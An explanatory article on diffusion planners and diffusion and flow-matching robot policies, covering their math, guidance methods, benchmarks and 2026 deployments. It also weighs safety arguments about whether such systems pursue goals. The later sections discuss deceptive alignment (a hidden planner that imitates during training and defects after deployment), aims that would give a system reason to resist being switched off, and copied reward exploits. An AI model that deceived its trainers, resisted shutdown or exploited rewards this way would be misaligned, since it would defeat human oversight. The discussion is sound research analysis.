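# Goals, reward exploitation and oversight in diffusion-based planners and robot policies

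## How diffusion models plan and control robots

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data by removing noise in many small steps. Image generators, which made the technique widely known, start with random pixels and end with a picture. In robotics, the model removes noise from a table of numbers that describes what a robot might do next, and the robot carries out part of the result.

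Diffusion models that plan or control robots come in two main forms. A diffusion planner generates a trajectory, which is a sequence of future states of the world, usually with the actions that lead from one to the next. A diffusion policy generates only actions, based on the robot's current camera and joint-sensor readings. Both can learn purely from recordings of earlier behavior. An engineer can also add a reward, a number that scores each state and action, to favor some behaviors over others. The total reward along a trajectory is its return. Much of the safety discussion depends on where the reward enters the system.

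### Adding noise and taking it away

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, introduced a planner named Diffuser, to their knowledge the first use of diffusion models for decision-making. Its training starts from a collection of recorded trajectories. Take one of them and call it $\tau^0$. A fixed procedure corrupts it over $N$ rounds, each of which shrinks the numbers slightly and adds a little Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. After $i$ rounds the result is

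$$\tau^i = \sqrt{\bar a_i}\,\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar a_i}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar a_i$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $i$ grows. By round $N$ practically nothing of the recording remains.

The network learns to undo the damage. For each training example, the program picks a recorded trajectory, a random noise level $i$ and a random $\epsilon$, mixes them by the formula above, and feeds the network the mixture together with the number $i$. The network outputs an estimate $\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)$ of the noise, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate:

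$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{i,\epsilon,\tau^0}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

This loss doesn't include a reward. The network learns which trajectories are common in the data, so it learns both how the world responds to actions and how whoever produced the data tended to act.

To generate a new trajectory, the program draws $\tau^N$ as pure noise and runs the network $N$ times. A closed formula converts each noise estimate into the mean $\mu$ of a slightly cleaner trajectory. The program then draws $\tau^{i-1}$ from a Gaussian with that mean and a preset covariance $\Sigma^i$, which sets how much randomness remains. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) explains why this works by treating the noise estimate as the slope of an energy landscape whose valleys lie where the training data are dense. Each denoising step is then a slightly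 random step downhill. Without steering, the generated trajectories follow the model's reference distribution.

In this notation, $s_t^i$ is the planned state at time $t$ in the world, with $i$ rounds of noise still to remove. Each round of denoising refines every moment of the plan together, rather than working forward in time. Janner and colleagues chose this because planning depends on the future as well as the past. If the robot must stand at a certain spot at time $T$, the right next state depends on that spot too.

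Within a single denoising step, though, the network in Diffuser relates only nearby moments. Agreement between neighbors spreads over many steps until the whole plan is coherent. This lets the model join pieces of different recordings into a plan that is close to the data without copying anything in it. For example, a model trained only on straight paths could produce V-shaped ones.

### Diffuser's planning loop

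Diffuser stores a plan $\tau$ as an array with one column per moment, from $t = 0$ to $t = T$. Each column holds the planned state $s_t$ with the planned action $a_t$ below it.

To the denoising network an action is just a few more numbers in the column. Alongside it, Janner and colleagues train a second network on the same trajectories, the guide $\mathcal{J}$, which takes a noisy trajectory and predicts its return. The planning loop uses both networks:

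1. Observe the current state $s$ and fill the whole array with Gaussian noise.
2. Run the denoising network on the array to get the mean $\mu$ of the next, slightly cleaner array.
3. Compute the guide's gradient $\nabla\mathcal{J}(\mu)$, the direction in which small changes to the planned states and actions would raise the predicted return fastest. Shift the mean to $\mu + \alpha\Sigma^i\nabla\mathcal{J}(\mu)$ and draw the next array from a Gaussian centered there.
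4. Overwrite the first state in the array with $s$, so that the plan begins where the robot actually is.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.
6. Execute the first action, throw the rest of the plan away, and go back to step 1.

The guidance scale $\alpha$ sets how much weight the guide gets. At zero, the loop produces ordinary samples from the reference distribution. The covariance $\Sigma^i$ also multiplies the gradient, and it shrinks as the plan gets cleaner, so the guide moves the plan most while it is still noisy. Between guidance steps, the denoising network draws the plan back toward trajectories like those in the data, so the final plan is not simply the trajectory with the highest predicted return.

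Control engineers have long used a method called receding-horizon control, which makes a new plan after every action. This lets the robot correct for surprises, but a diffusion planner must then run its network many times per action. Janner and colleagues reduced the number of runs by adding a few rounds of noise to the previous plan and denoising from there. On one simulated walking task, they could use a tenth of the usual denoising steps with little loss of performance.

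In some tasks, the robot only has to reach a particular place, and there is no natural reward to maximize. Diffuser handles these tasks by filling in missing parts of the array, much as an image model can restore the torn corner of a photograph. The program writes the current state into the first column and the goal into the last, and rewrites both after every denoising step. (Step 4 above does the same for the start of the plan.) The network fills the columns between with states and actions that plausibly connect the two. This method needs no guide or gradient, and setting a new destination means changing one column. In their maze experiments, Janner and colleagues ran the resulting plan from beginning to end without replanning. A diffusion planner can therefore work without the replanning loop, in which case it does not react to surprises.

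### Reward as evidence

Janner and colleagues derive the guided shift in step 3 from a framework called control as inference, which recasts finding the best plan as working out which plan is probable, supposing that it was a good one.

Let $\mathcal{O}_t$ be a yes-or-no variable meaning that the robot behaved optimally at moment $t$, and define its probability through the reward:

$$p(\mathcal{O}_t = 1) = \exp\big(r(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

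For this to be a probability the reward cannot be positive, but subtracting a constant from every reward fixes that and changes nothing below. Now suppose that every moment of the trajectory was optimal. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\tau \mid \mathcal{O}_{1:T}=1) \;\propto\; p(\tau)\prod_t \exp\big(r(s_t,a_t)\big) \;=\; p(\tau)\,\exp\big(\mathcal{J}(\tau)\big).$$

The product of exponentials equals the exponential of a sum, and that sum is the return $\mathcal{J}(\tau)$. With a guidance scale $\alpha$, the target becomes $p_\alpha(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\exp(\alpha\mathcal{J}(\tau))$. This is called the exponential tilt, and it reweights the reference distribution $p(\tau)$ in favor of high return.

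Suppose the reference distribution contains two plans, a common one with probability 0.9 and return 1, and a rare one with probability 0.1 and return 3. The tilt raises the rare plan's probability to about 45% at $\alpha = 1$ and about 86% at $\alpha = 2$. A third plan with zero probability under the reference distribution would stay at zero at any scale, however high its return. But a trained network almost never assigns a plan exactly zero probability, so the exponential weight on a high-return plan can outweigh the very small probability the network gives it.

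The tilt also has a second description that is handy for thinking about errors. Among all distributions $q$ over trajectories, it is the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\mathcal{J}(\tau)] - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far $q$ has moved from the reference distribution $p$. Multiply this expression by $\alpha$ and it equals a constant minus $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\alpha)$, which is largest exactly when $q = p_\alpha$. So a guided planner that worked perfectly would be maximizing return while paying a fee for unusual behavior, and $\alpha$ sets the fee. People who stress the first half of that sentence tend to see an optimizer in it. People who stress the second half see an imitator with a bias.

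Taking logarithms and then gradients leads back to the algorithm:

$$\nabla\log p_\alpha(\tau) = \nabla\log p(\tau) + \alpha\nabla\mathcal{J}(\tau).$$

The denoising network supplies the first term and the guide the second. This is exact only for clean trajectories. Partway through denoising, the correct guidance depends on the rewards of all the plans that denoising could still produce, which nobody can compute in practice. Janner and colleagues use a Gaussian approximation that holds when the probability of optimality varies smoothly enough with the plan. Guided planners therefore sample only approximately from the tilted distribution, and the error can do damage even when the reward is correct.

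### Four ways for a reward to enter

One way a reward can shape behavior is through a guide's gradient. Unlike other routes, this keeps the reward outside the denoising network, so an engineer can swap in a different guide, or add the gradients of several, without retraining anything else. However, the guide needs a usable gradient at noisy, partly denoised plans, so a learned return predictor has to be reliable on those plans as well as on finished ones.

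Return conditioning does away with the separate guide. Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, built a planner of this kind, the Decision Diffuser. They attach to every training trajectory its return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and give the network that number as an extra input $y$. The network also learns to work with a blank, $\varnothing$, in place of the number. At planning time it produces both noise estimates, and the program combines them:

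$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\tau^k,\varnothing,k) + \omega\big(\epsilon_\theta(\tau^k,y,k) - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^k,\varnothing,k)\big),$$

with $k$ counting rounds of noise and $y$ set to 1, the top of the scale. The number $\omega$ serves as a guidance scale. At $\omega = 1$ the formula yields the plain conditional model, and above 1 it exaggerates whatever distinguishes high-return trajectories from average ones. By Bayes' rule the bracketed difference is, up to sign and scale, the gradient of $\log p(y\mid\tau^k)$. A return-conditioned model thus contains a guide implicitly, spread through the same weights as everything else, where no one can take it out and inspect it.

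The Decision Diffuser also differs from Diffuser in that it generates only states, because actions such as joint torques change abruptly and are hard to model. A small separate network then works out which action leads from the present state to the next planned one. Ajay and colleagues also condition the model on things other than return, such as constraints or named skills. In their example, some training trajectories end inside a large circle and others end outside a smaller one, and the model combines the two conditions to generate trajectories that end in the ring between them. They argue that because the model is trained only to fit data, it avoids the drift away from the dataset that can occur in reinforcement learning from recorded data. This is true of the training loss, but experiments are needed to show whether it still holds at $\omega$ well above 1.

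Selection is the crudest method and possibly the easiest to reason about. The program draws $n$ plans from the reference distribution, scores each one, and executes the best. It needs no gradient, so the score can come from a simulator, a hand-written rule or a person. Unlike guidance, selection also guarantees a limit on how far the distribution of executed plans can move from the reference distribution. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ draws, so selection can make it at most $n$ times as likely as before, and the KL divergence from the reference distribution stays below $\log n$.

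Training on reward changes the generator. The robot or a simulation of it tries different actions, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring behavior more frequent. The trained system can then run without the reward function. The behavior that the reward favored is now part of the reference distribution, so a supervisor inspecting the running system has no separate reward function to read, switch off or replace. Companies already train large robot models this way. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes the firm MicroAGI using reinforcement learning in simulation to further train NVIDIA's GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables with a robot arm.

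### Diffusion policies and action chunks

Most robots that use diffusion today do not plan as Diffuser does. Their methods descend from the diffusion policy of Chi and colleagues, which generates actions by denoising, without predicting future states. A diffusion policy models only $p(A_t \mid O_t)$, the distribution of upcoming actions $A_t$ given recent observations $O_t$, rather than the joint distribution of states and actions. It is trained with the loss above, but the network takes camera images as an extra input and denoises an action sequence instead of the full array. The training data come from human demonstrations, and training again uses no reward.

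This design is faster because the network processes the images only once per decision, however many denoising steps follow, and doesn't have to predict what the scene will look like later. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 denoising steps but used 10 on the robot, which took 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Across 15 tasks from four benchmarks, their method beat earlier ways of learning from demonstrations by 46.9% on average. However, because the array contains no states, a goal can no longer be written into its last column and has to be given as another input.

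A diffusion policy generates actions in chunks. At each decision, it takes the last $T_o$ observations, generates $T_p$ future actions, and executes the first $T_a$ of them before generating another chunk. Chi and colleagues explain why with a task in which a robot must get around a T-shaped block to push it from below. Demonstrators sometimes went left and sometimes right. A policy that picks each action separately may alternate between left and right and jitter in front of the block. Denoising a whole chunk together keeps the robot on one side. The random starting noise helps determine which side, so two runs from the same position can differ, and the policy doesn't compare where the two routes lead. It also uses no new camera images while the robot executes the $T_a$ actions, so it can't respond to a person who intervenes until it generates the next chunk.

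### Flow matching and the robots of 2026

Current robot models mostly replace step-by-step denoising with flow matching, a close relative. Draw random noise $a_0$, take a demonstrated action chunk $a$, and connect them with a straight line, $a_u = (1-u)a_0 + u\,a$, where $u$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (action) and has nothing to do with time in the world. The network learns the velocity along such lines. As Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, write it, the best possible answer under the squared-error loss is

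$$v^*(a_u, u \mid s, \ell) = \mathbb{E}\left[a - a_0 \mid a_u, u, s, \ell\right],$$

the average direction from noise to demonstrated action, given the observation $s$ and the instruction $\ell$. To act, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the learned velocity in a handful of steps.

The best-known vision-language-action models (VLAs) produce movement this way. A VLA builds on a network that already connects pictures with text, and adds a part that turns the network's internal representation of the scene and the instruction into motor commands. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes how π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, uses a flow-matching "action expert" to turn Gaussian noise into an action chunk, conditioned on the observation. Its successor π0.5 works the same way. The humanoid model in *GR00T N1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has a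 vision-language module that interprets the scene and a diffusion transformer that generates the movements, and the two are trained together. For the later N1.5, NVIDIA kept the flow-matching loss and added a second loss that aligns the model's internal state with an encoding of future camera images, so the model learns something about the future without generating those images.

In 2026, some robot models went back to predicting the future along with actions. NVIDIA presented one such "world action model", GR00T 2, in November. According to 易 (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Huxiu in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, it uses a single diffusion transformer to generate future camera frames and robot actions together, which allows it to learn from about 403,000 hours of first-person human video that contains no motor commands. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) is an open model of the same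 type with 7 billion parameters. *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can use the same weights to generate actions alone when speed matters, or actions and futures together when accuracy does.

World action models are hard to classify as either planners or policies. They output future states, as a planner does, but they can generate an action and a matching image of its result without choosing the action because of that result. Choosing actions by their results also requires a way to score the images.

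Deployment has begun but is still at an early stage. In March NVIDIA (2026) opened early access to GR00T N1.7 under a commercial license and listed AGIBOT, LG Electronics and NEURA Robotics among the firms adopting its GR00T N models for humanoids. Docca reports that by November Foxconn was using GR00T 2 to manufacture servers, while Siemens and the laundry-robot firm Nexuni were still evaluating it. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a wheel loader in Utah filling a dump truck on a commercial job with nobody in the cab. Most of the other machines it presents ran on cloud-hosted models. Dina (2026) reports in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that the company still had no revenue in late October.

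GR00T 2's reported success on new tasks depends on the measure. Without demonstrations of the tasks, it completed 40 of 50 "at least once", according to Docca, but its average success rate was 40%, according to 易. 易 also reports that the average rose to 95% after five demonstrations per task.

General-purpose language models can now also control robots directly, but slowly. According to 易, a single inference takes 18.56 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and about 124 milliseconds for the fast version of GR00T 2. Because of this difference, diffusion and flow-matching decoders will probably continue to generate the arm's movements for some time, even where a language model decides what the arm should do.

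### RL policies, and three questions about goals

The usual comparison is with a policy trained by reinforcement learning (RL). *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) gives the training objectives of both imitation and RL. Imitation raises the probability of the actions an expert took, $\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid h,c)]$, where $h$ is the history of observations and $c$ the task. RL raises the expected return of the policy's own behavior, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(x_t,a_t,c)\right]$, where $x_t$ is the state of the world and the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The RL objective has no term for matching earlier behavior, though in practice engineers often add one. An RL policy can therefore act very differently from any person, for better or worse. A typical RL policy also goes from observation to action in one pass, without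 writing out a plan or using a reward function at run time. The contrast is in training, not architecture, so a diffusion policy whose weights an engineer has tuned on reward is also an RL policy.

None of this yet settles whether any of these systems has a goal. A thermostat has a goal in a loose sense, but safety depends on a narrower one, because the worry is about machines that find unforeseen means to a wrong end and keep pursuing it when people try to correct them. Three questions help determine whether a system has a goal in this narrower sense.

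If a system chooses actions based on their predicted consequences, changing the prediction while holding the observation fixed should change the action. Such a system can choose a harmful method because it scores well, even if no demonstrator used it. Guided Diffuser works this way by design, since its guide scores predicted states. A plain diffusion policy is not designed with such a step, although the network could in principle have learned an equivalent during training.

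Researchers can test whether a robot's aim persists in new situations by putting the cup in an unfamiliar place, or blocking the usual path, and checking whether the robot still works toward the same result by other means. A robot that fails this test is unreliable. It is arguably worse if the robot passes with the wrong aim, because it then pursues the wrong thing competently.

Diffuser's objective is a sum that stops at the last column of the array. Replanning moves that window forward, and a guide trained to predict more distant rewards would lengthen it, but neither carries anything past the end of the episode, the single run that ends when the task finishes or someone resets the robot. This limit matters because only a system whose aim extends beyond the current episode has a standing reason to avoid being switched off, or to accept a lower return in this episode for a better position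 afterward.

The answers can differ from each other, and they depend on what counts as the system. A denoising network alone has no reward to maximize. The answer to the first question might change once the network has a guide and a replanning loop around it. In the layered setup that 易 describes for GR00T 2, a separate reasoning model plans and checks progress while the diffusion model executes. A robot built this way could pursue an aim that its diffusion model alone does not have.

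## The view that these systems imitate and do not pursue goals

On one view, a diffusion model that learns only from demonstrations is safer than an RL policy almost by construction, because it copies human behavior that was never very dangerous. Defenders of this view were mostly thinking of language models or of imitation in general, and some steps of their argument apply to robots much better than others.

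### The generative-episodic argument

In October 2022 Michael Glass posted *Generative, Episodic Objectives for Safe AI* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The post is about models that write text, though it briefly mentions image generators. It does not mention robots. Glass argues that two features of ordinary training would keep text models safe even if their abilities became superhuman.

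A generative objective trains a model to produce whatever is likely under its training data. Glass uses the term "attack text" for a dangerous output, such as a program with hidden code that copies the AI to other machines. The web contains plenty of scams and vandalism but almost no attack texts, so writing one never lowers the training loss.

The other is an episodic objective, meaning that training scores only the current document, not what happens afterward. A very capable model might understand that a worm hidden in its code would help it write better text in future, and that a worm aimed at pesticide controls would increase the number of insects. Glass expects both facts to have the same negligible effect on what it writes.

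Glass thinks either the generative objective or the episodic one would be enough on its own. With only the episodic objective, a hostile plan would have to succeed within one episode, which Glass takes to be under ten hours of human-equivalent work. A model trained only on the generative objective would have learned from data that contain no attacks.

One worry is that a trained model could contain an optimizer with its own objective, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction but humans want many other things. Glass answers that evolution shapes motives very indirectly, through genes that build proteins that build brains, whereas training adjusts a model's parameters directly. Training is therefore likely to teach a simple property like "plans must produce results within the episode." A model that waited for training to end would have to use parameters to detect whether it had ended,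 and every update would push those parameters toward something more useful during training.

Engineers also run outer loops around training, for example to tune its settings, and these loops could in principle favor models whose effects extend beyond a single episode. Glass replies that such loops adjust tens of numbers over fewer than a thousand rounds, which is too small a search to find a complex strategy.

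No experiments support these arguments, which rest on plausibility. The reply about outer loops also omits one that matters for robots, since a company could retrain its model on recordings of its own robots at work. That loop changes every weight, and if the company keeps only the successful runs, the selection acts as a reward. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, another LessWrong post, suggests that agents that learn from their own trajectories in this way may keep some of the safety advantages of imitation, partly because a newly discovered trick may take a long time to become common.

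### Cohen and Hutter's argument

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a wider argument about any advanced learner trained to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very badly, which an advanced imitator should be unlikely to do.

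The argument assumes that the demonstrators are people, that the learner imitates them well in the situations it encounters and not just on its training data, and that no other training pressure, such as a reward, shapes the learner. It also assumes that no planner hidden inside the learner takes over its outputs. Most of the paper is about this last assumption.

The best-known account of a hidden planner is deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and others described in 2019 for RL agents and which Cohen and Hutter adapt to imitation. In this account, a planner inside the network imitates well during training so that updates don't change it, then pursues its own goals after deployment. Cohen and Hutter object that the planner would need to believe in a world that outlasts the next update, although it has never observed its outputs affecting such a world. They add that its only useful job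 during training would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work just as well, so updates should gradually remove the planner.

Cohen and Hutter say this argument is not conclusive, because the planner and the imitator may overlap in networks that reuse weights. They still expect the overlapping weights to drift toward imitation. This caveat applies to diffusion models because they run the same network at every denoising step.

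The paper contrasts imitators with RL agents and other long-term planners, which engineers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Its argument therefore doesn't cover a robot model fine-tuned on reward. Penalizing such a model for departing from its training data doesn't necessarily change this, since Cohen, Hutter and colleagues found in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that keeping an advanced RL agent close to an imitative model does not reliably control it.

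### Executed actions

In one respect, the case for this view is stronger for robots than the one Glass made for text. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes what engineers call an episode from the period over which training actually pushes a model to optimize outcomes. For a plain diffusion policy, that period has no length, because the network's outputs during training do not change the world, and the next example comes from the same recordings regardless.

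When a robot is running, an action chunk moves its arm at once, whereas a text does nothing until somebody uses it. *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence* describes a theoretical agent whose safety depends on a delay between its output and any effect on the outside world. The agent is sealed in a room with its operator and cannot affect anything outside until the operator leaves, which ends the episode. By then, it has received all its rewards. A robot in a kitchen or a factory, by contrast, affects the world throughout the episode.

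A robot also does not need anything like an attack text to do harm. A sweep of the arm that is harmless over an empty bench is dangerous when someone's hand is there. Glass's argument relies heavily on the absence of malicious examples, which offers little protection here.

### Errors that carry the robot off its data

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* acknowledges that if demonstrators never knock over a vase, a model of their behavior will rarely do so either. But if a small error brings the robot's arm closer to the vase than any demonstrator went, the model has no examples to guide it and may behave wildly.

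In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors in operation can exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even in stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish from the demonstrations. Each system has its own expert, and an imitator that copies the experts well enough on the data destabilizes one of the systems.

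This result need not apply to diffusion policies, because their randomness varies with the situation. In a simulation that Simchowitz and colleagues built to be hard, a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary imitation, and executing chunks of four or eight actions helped further. Over time, though, sending no commands worked better than any of the learned policies. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

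Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, put a formula on the benefit of chunks. Let $\epsilon$ be the error on the demonstrator's own states and $H$ the number of steps. In the worst case, a policy that looks at the current state before every action loses performance on the order of

$$2^H\epsilon, \quad\text{against at most about}\quad (k+1)^{H/k}\epsilon$$

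for a policy that executes $k$ actions from each chunk, provided that it predicts the whole chunk well. With $H = 20$ and $k = 10$, the multipliers are about a million and 121. The worst case is often too gloomy. When each command simply sets the arm's position, the loss grows only with the square of $H$.

Choosing actions in chunks also makes a large difference in practice. Lazzati and colleagues trained diffusion policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations. Policies that chose one action at a time from the current image succeeded 68.9% of the time, while those that chose several actions at once succeeded 89.2% of the time. On a harder task from another benchmark, hanging up a tool, the success rates were 28.0% and 75.2%.

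A policy that chose one action at a time from an old image did better still on Libero-90, at 94.0%. This counts against Chi and colleagues' explanation that chunks help by keeping the robot committed to one course. Lazzati and colleagues argue that the older image helps because fewer errors had built up when it was taken, so it looks more like the training data. On the tool task, however, the delayed policy reached only 51.6%, so delay alone doesn't explain the results. This is awkward for a supervisor, because these policies stay close to their demonstrations partly by relying less on current observations, including those of a person who has just stepped in.

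Engineers can also limit drift with low-level controllers that pull the robot back toward its planned path and with suitable smoothing of the data. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) gives conditions, mainly these two, under which an imitator stays near the expert's trajectories. In one test, a diffusion model that used both methods did better after one demonstration than a model without them did after ten.

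*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a guarantee for an imitator that can ask the demonstrator for help. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control, its probability has an upper bound when the imitator acts instead. The bound depends on the imitator handing decisions to the demonstrator when it is uncertain, which it needs to do less and less often. A standard diffusion policy has no way to hand over a decision and always outputs an action.

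This drift refutes the everyday version of the claim, that a robot trained on safe behavior will behave safely. But the drift doesn't amount to pursuing a goal and gives no reason to expect a robot to seize power, so Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction can still hold.

### Goals inside the demonstrations

People who record demonstrations have goals, and a model may have to represent those goals to reproduce their behavior well in an unfamiliar kitchen. Eliezer Yudkowsky has similarly argued that an imitator able to simulate human planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator would need only the human kind of planning, which is decent but a bit lazy. They add that nobody has shown why it would carry out the resulting plans to pursue goals of its own.

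A robot carries out its policy's outputs, but these are still predictions of what the demonstrator would do. The view is therefore most defensible in a weaker form: an excellent imitator might well pursue goals, but they would be its demonstrators' goals, and it would pursue them in roughly the way its demonstrators do. Whether current policies pursue goals even in this sense is an empirical question, and some appear largely to replay recorded motions.

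David Krueger has raised the concern that "do X optimally" is often a simpler rule than "do X as a person would", so a learner might settle on the simpler rule and act in ways no person would. Cohen and Hutter answer that the learner has to fit all of its data, most of which is plainly not optimal, and that people couldn't assemble a purely optimal dataset because they can't recognize optimal plans. This answer is weaker for robots, whose datasets can be narrow. For example, anyone can collect shortest paths through a maze, and a planner could learn "take the shortest path" from them, though this would do little harm inside a maze.

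The demonstrators' goals may also extend past the end of the recording. Glass notes that all people care about the future beyond their current task. If operators always finish by putting the robot on its charger, a model that copies them will also prepare the robot for later tasks, without any training signal about those tasks. Charging is harmless, but this shows that an episodic loss does not guarantee behavior that serves only the current episode.

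Some training recordings come from other AI systems instead of people. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, see potentially fatal problems in models that end up predicting what other AIs would do. In robotics, the problem is fairly mundane at present. If an RL policy learned to exploit an error in its reward, a diffusion model trained on its runs would copy the exploit, even without access to the reward.

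### How far ahead a plan reaches

The last column of a diffusion planner's array resembles the episodic limit, since the plan ends there. In Diffuser, this limit is partly a setting that people choose each time they run the model, because the calling program sets the plan's length by how many columns of noise it supplies. An engineer can supply more columns to get a longer plan, although plans much longer than the training recordings tend to be poor.

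The most direct objection about robots came from a commenter on Glass's post, who agreed with its main point but asked what it implied for teams that plan with diffusion. A diffusion planner has to make a whole plan consistent, and training pushes it to recover that consistency from noise in every direction, whereas a text model that writes one word after another only has to predict the next word well. The commenter suggested that a very strong planner might therefore base its early steps on consequences much further in the future. It could then suffer from goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong aim. The person who replied had never heard of diffusion for planning and asked for a reference, but said that a diffusion model for text would still have a generative, episodic objective. The exchange ended with a link to Diffuser's web page.

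Part of the objection is already true of Diffuser, since a goal written into the last column of a plan shapes everything before it. The further claims, that stronger planners will reason about distant consequences and generalize further than word-by-word models, are conjectures, and the thread contains no experiments that support them. Diffuser's design is even some evidence against them, since each denoising step relates only nearby moments.

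Later evidence from mazes also suggests a less purposeful explanation. Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, trained a diffusion planner on maze paths selected so that their lengths were spread evenly between 3.80 and 4.65. The paths it generated looked plausible individually, but as a group they were too long. An observer might conclude that the planner had learned to prefer long routes.

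Nishi and colleagues reproduced the shift without assuming any such preference. They took the training paths, swapped small pieces for similar-looking pieces of other paths, added a little noise, and measured the lengths again. These changes tend to lengthen a path because small detours add distance more easily than they remove it. When they matched the overall size of these changes to that of the planner's errors, the predicted lengths closely followed the real ones.

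The result also weakens the generative half of Glass's argument, because each path can resemble the training data even when the overall mix of paths does not. Nishi and colleagues reweighted the training set to compensate, but this did not help and sometimes made the mismatch worse. They used a small planner in a simple maze, so the commenter's worry about much stronger planners remains untested.

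## The view that a guided planner is an optimizer with a replaceable goal

The imitation view is about the trained network, which is only part of what runs on a robot with a guided planner. On the opposing view, the network, guide and replanning loop together form an optimizer, even if the network has learned only what trajectories look like. The planning loop is in the source code, so this view doesn't depend on finding a planner hidden in the weights.

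An engineer can test this view by changing the score without changing the weights. If the view is right, the robot's behavior should change to suit the new score, sometimes in ways that no demonstration contains, whereas a pure imitator would keep doing what its demonstrators did.

### One network, several tasks

Janner and colleagues ran an early version of this test with a simulated robot arm and blocks. They trained one Diffuser network on 10,000 demonstrations from a conventional planning program, then used it for three tasks: building the tallest tower it could, stacking the blocks in a specified order, and moving them to match a new arrangement. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a perfect execution, Diffuser scored 58.7, 45.6 and 58.9. CQL, an RL algorithm that learns from recorded data, scored 24.4 on the first task and zero on the other two.

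Only the specified order and the new arrangement needed guides. For these, Janner and colleagues combined a classifier, which scores whether the right two blocks end up stacked in the right order, with a function that rewards contact between the arm and the block early in the plan. For the tall tower, they sampled from the network without a guide, because the demonstrations already showed tower building. The score of 58.7 therefore reflects how much purposeful-looking behavior the network produces unguided, and is not evidence about replaceable goals.

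In the maze experiments, the robot received a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and reaching the goal could take hundreds of steps. The training recordings showed a controller traveling between randomly chosen places, so they did not favor any one destination. With a fixed goal, Diffuser averaged 119.5, compared with 47.0 for the best RL baseline, IQL (implicit Q-learning). A score above 100 beats a reference expert.

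Janner and colleagues then moved the goal at the start of every episode. Without retraining, Diffuser averaged 129.4. IQL, which they retrained with the goal as an extra input, averaged 16.9. MPPI, a standard optimizer that tries many random action sequences and favors the better ones, averaged only 21.5. It had a perfect model of the maze's physics, but that was not enough to find a long route.

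Diffuser also went beyond its demonstrations by assembling V-shaped paths from straight-line data, but Janner and colleagues present these paths as an illustration and give no success rate.

For simulated walking, Diffuser used a guide that predicts return. It averaged 77.5 across nine datasets, against 51.9 for ordinary imitation of the same recordings and 77.6 for CQL. The gap over imitation was widest where the recordings varied in quality. On one such dataset, for a hopping robot, Diffuser scored 93.6 and imitation scored 18.1. The imitator was a different kind of network, so the guide may not account for the whole gap.

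One negative result complicates the optimizer view. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only to predict the effects of actions, inside MPPI, the combination did no better than random. They suggest that Diffuser works because it couples modeling with planning, not because it predicts especially well. Much of the search for a coherent plan therefore happens during denoising, which the guide can only influence, so the network does more than supply imitations to a separate optimizer.

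### Searching for better plans

A guide's gradient points uphill from wherever the plan already is. If the score has a broad, low peak and a narrow, high one, guidance will usually end up on the broad one. Jeon, Min and Park (2025), in *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, add a wider search without changing the network's weights:

1. Generate a batch of varied "parent" plans. The program checks which features of the state affect the guide's score. It pushes the parents apart in the features that don't, such as the arm's joint angles, and can apply the guide's gradient to those that do, such as block positions.
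2. Pick a random moment in each parent, keep the plan up to that moment, add noise to the rest, and denoise it again under the guide. This produces a "child" plan.
3. Score every parent and child and select the best.
4. Execute the whole plan, or only its first action before searching again.

Jeon and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to choose where to put four blocks. Each block earned half a point on the broad peak or a full point on the narrow one. The tree search scored 66.8, against 31.1 for Diffuser and 35.7 for drawing many guided plans and keeping the best. The simpler methods often piled all the blocks in one place. Removing the child plans cut the score to 35.5, but removing the step that pushes parent plans apart only lowered it to 66.6, so nearly all of the gain came from reworking plans the planner had already found. The network had learned from block-stacking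 demonstrations and had no training on this task.

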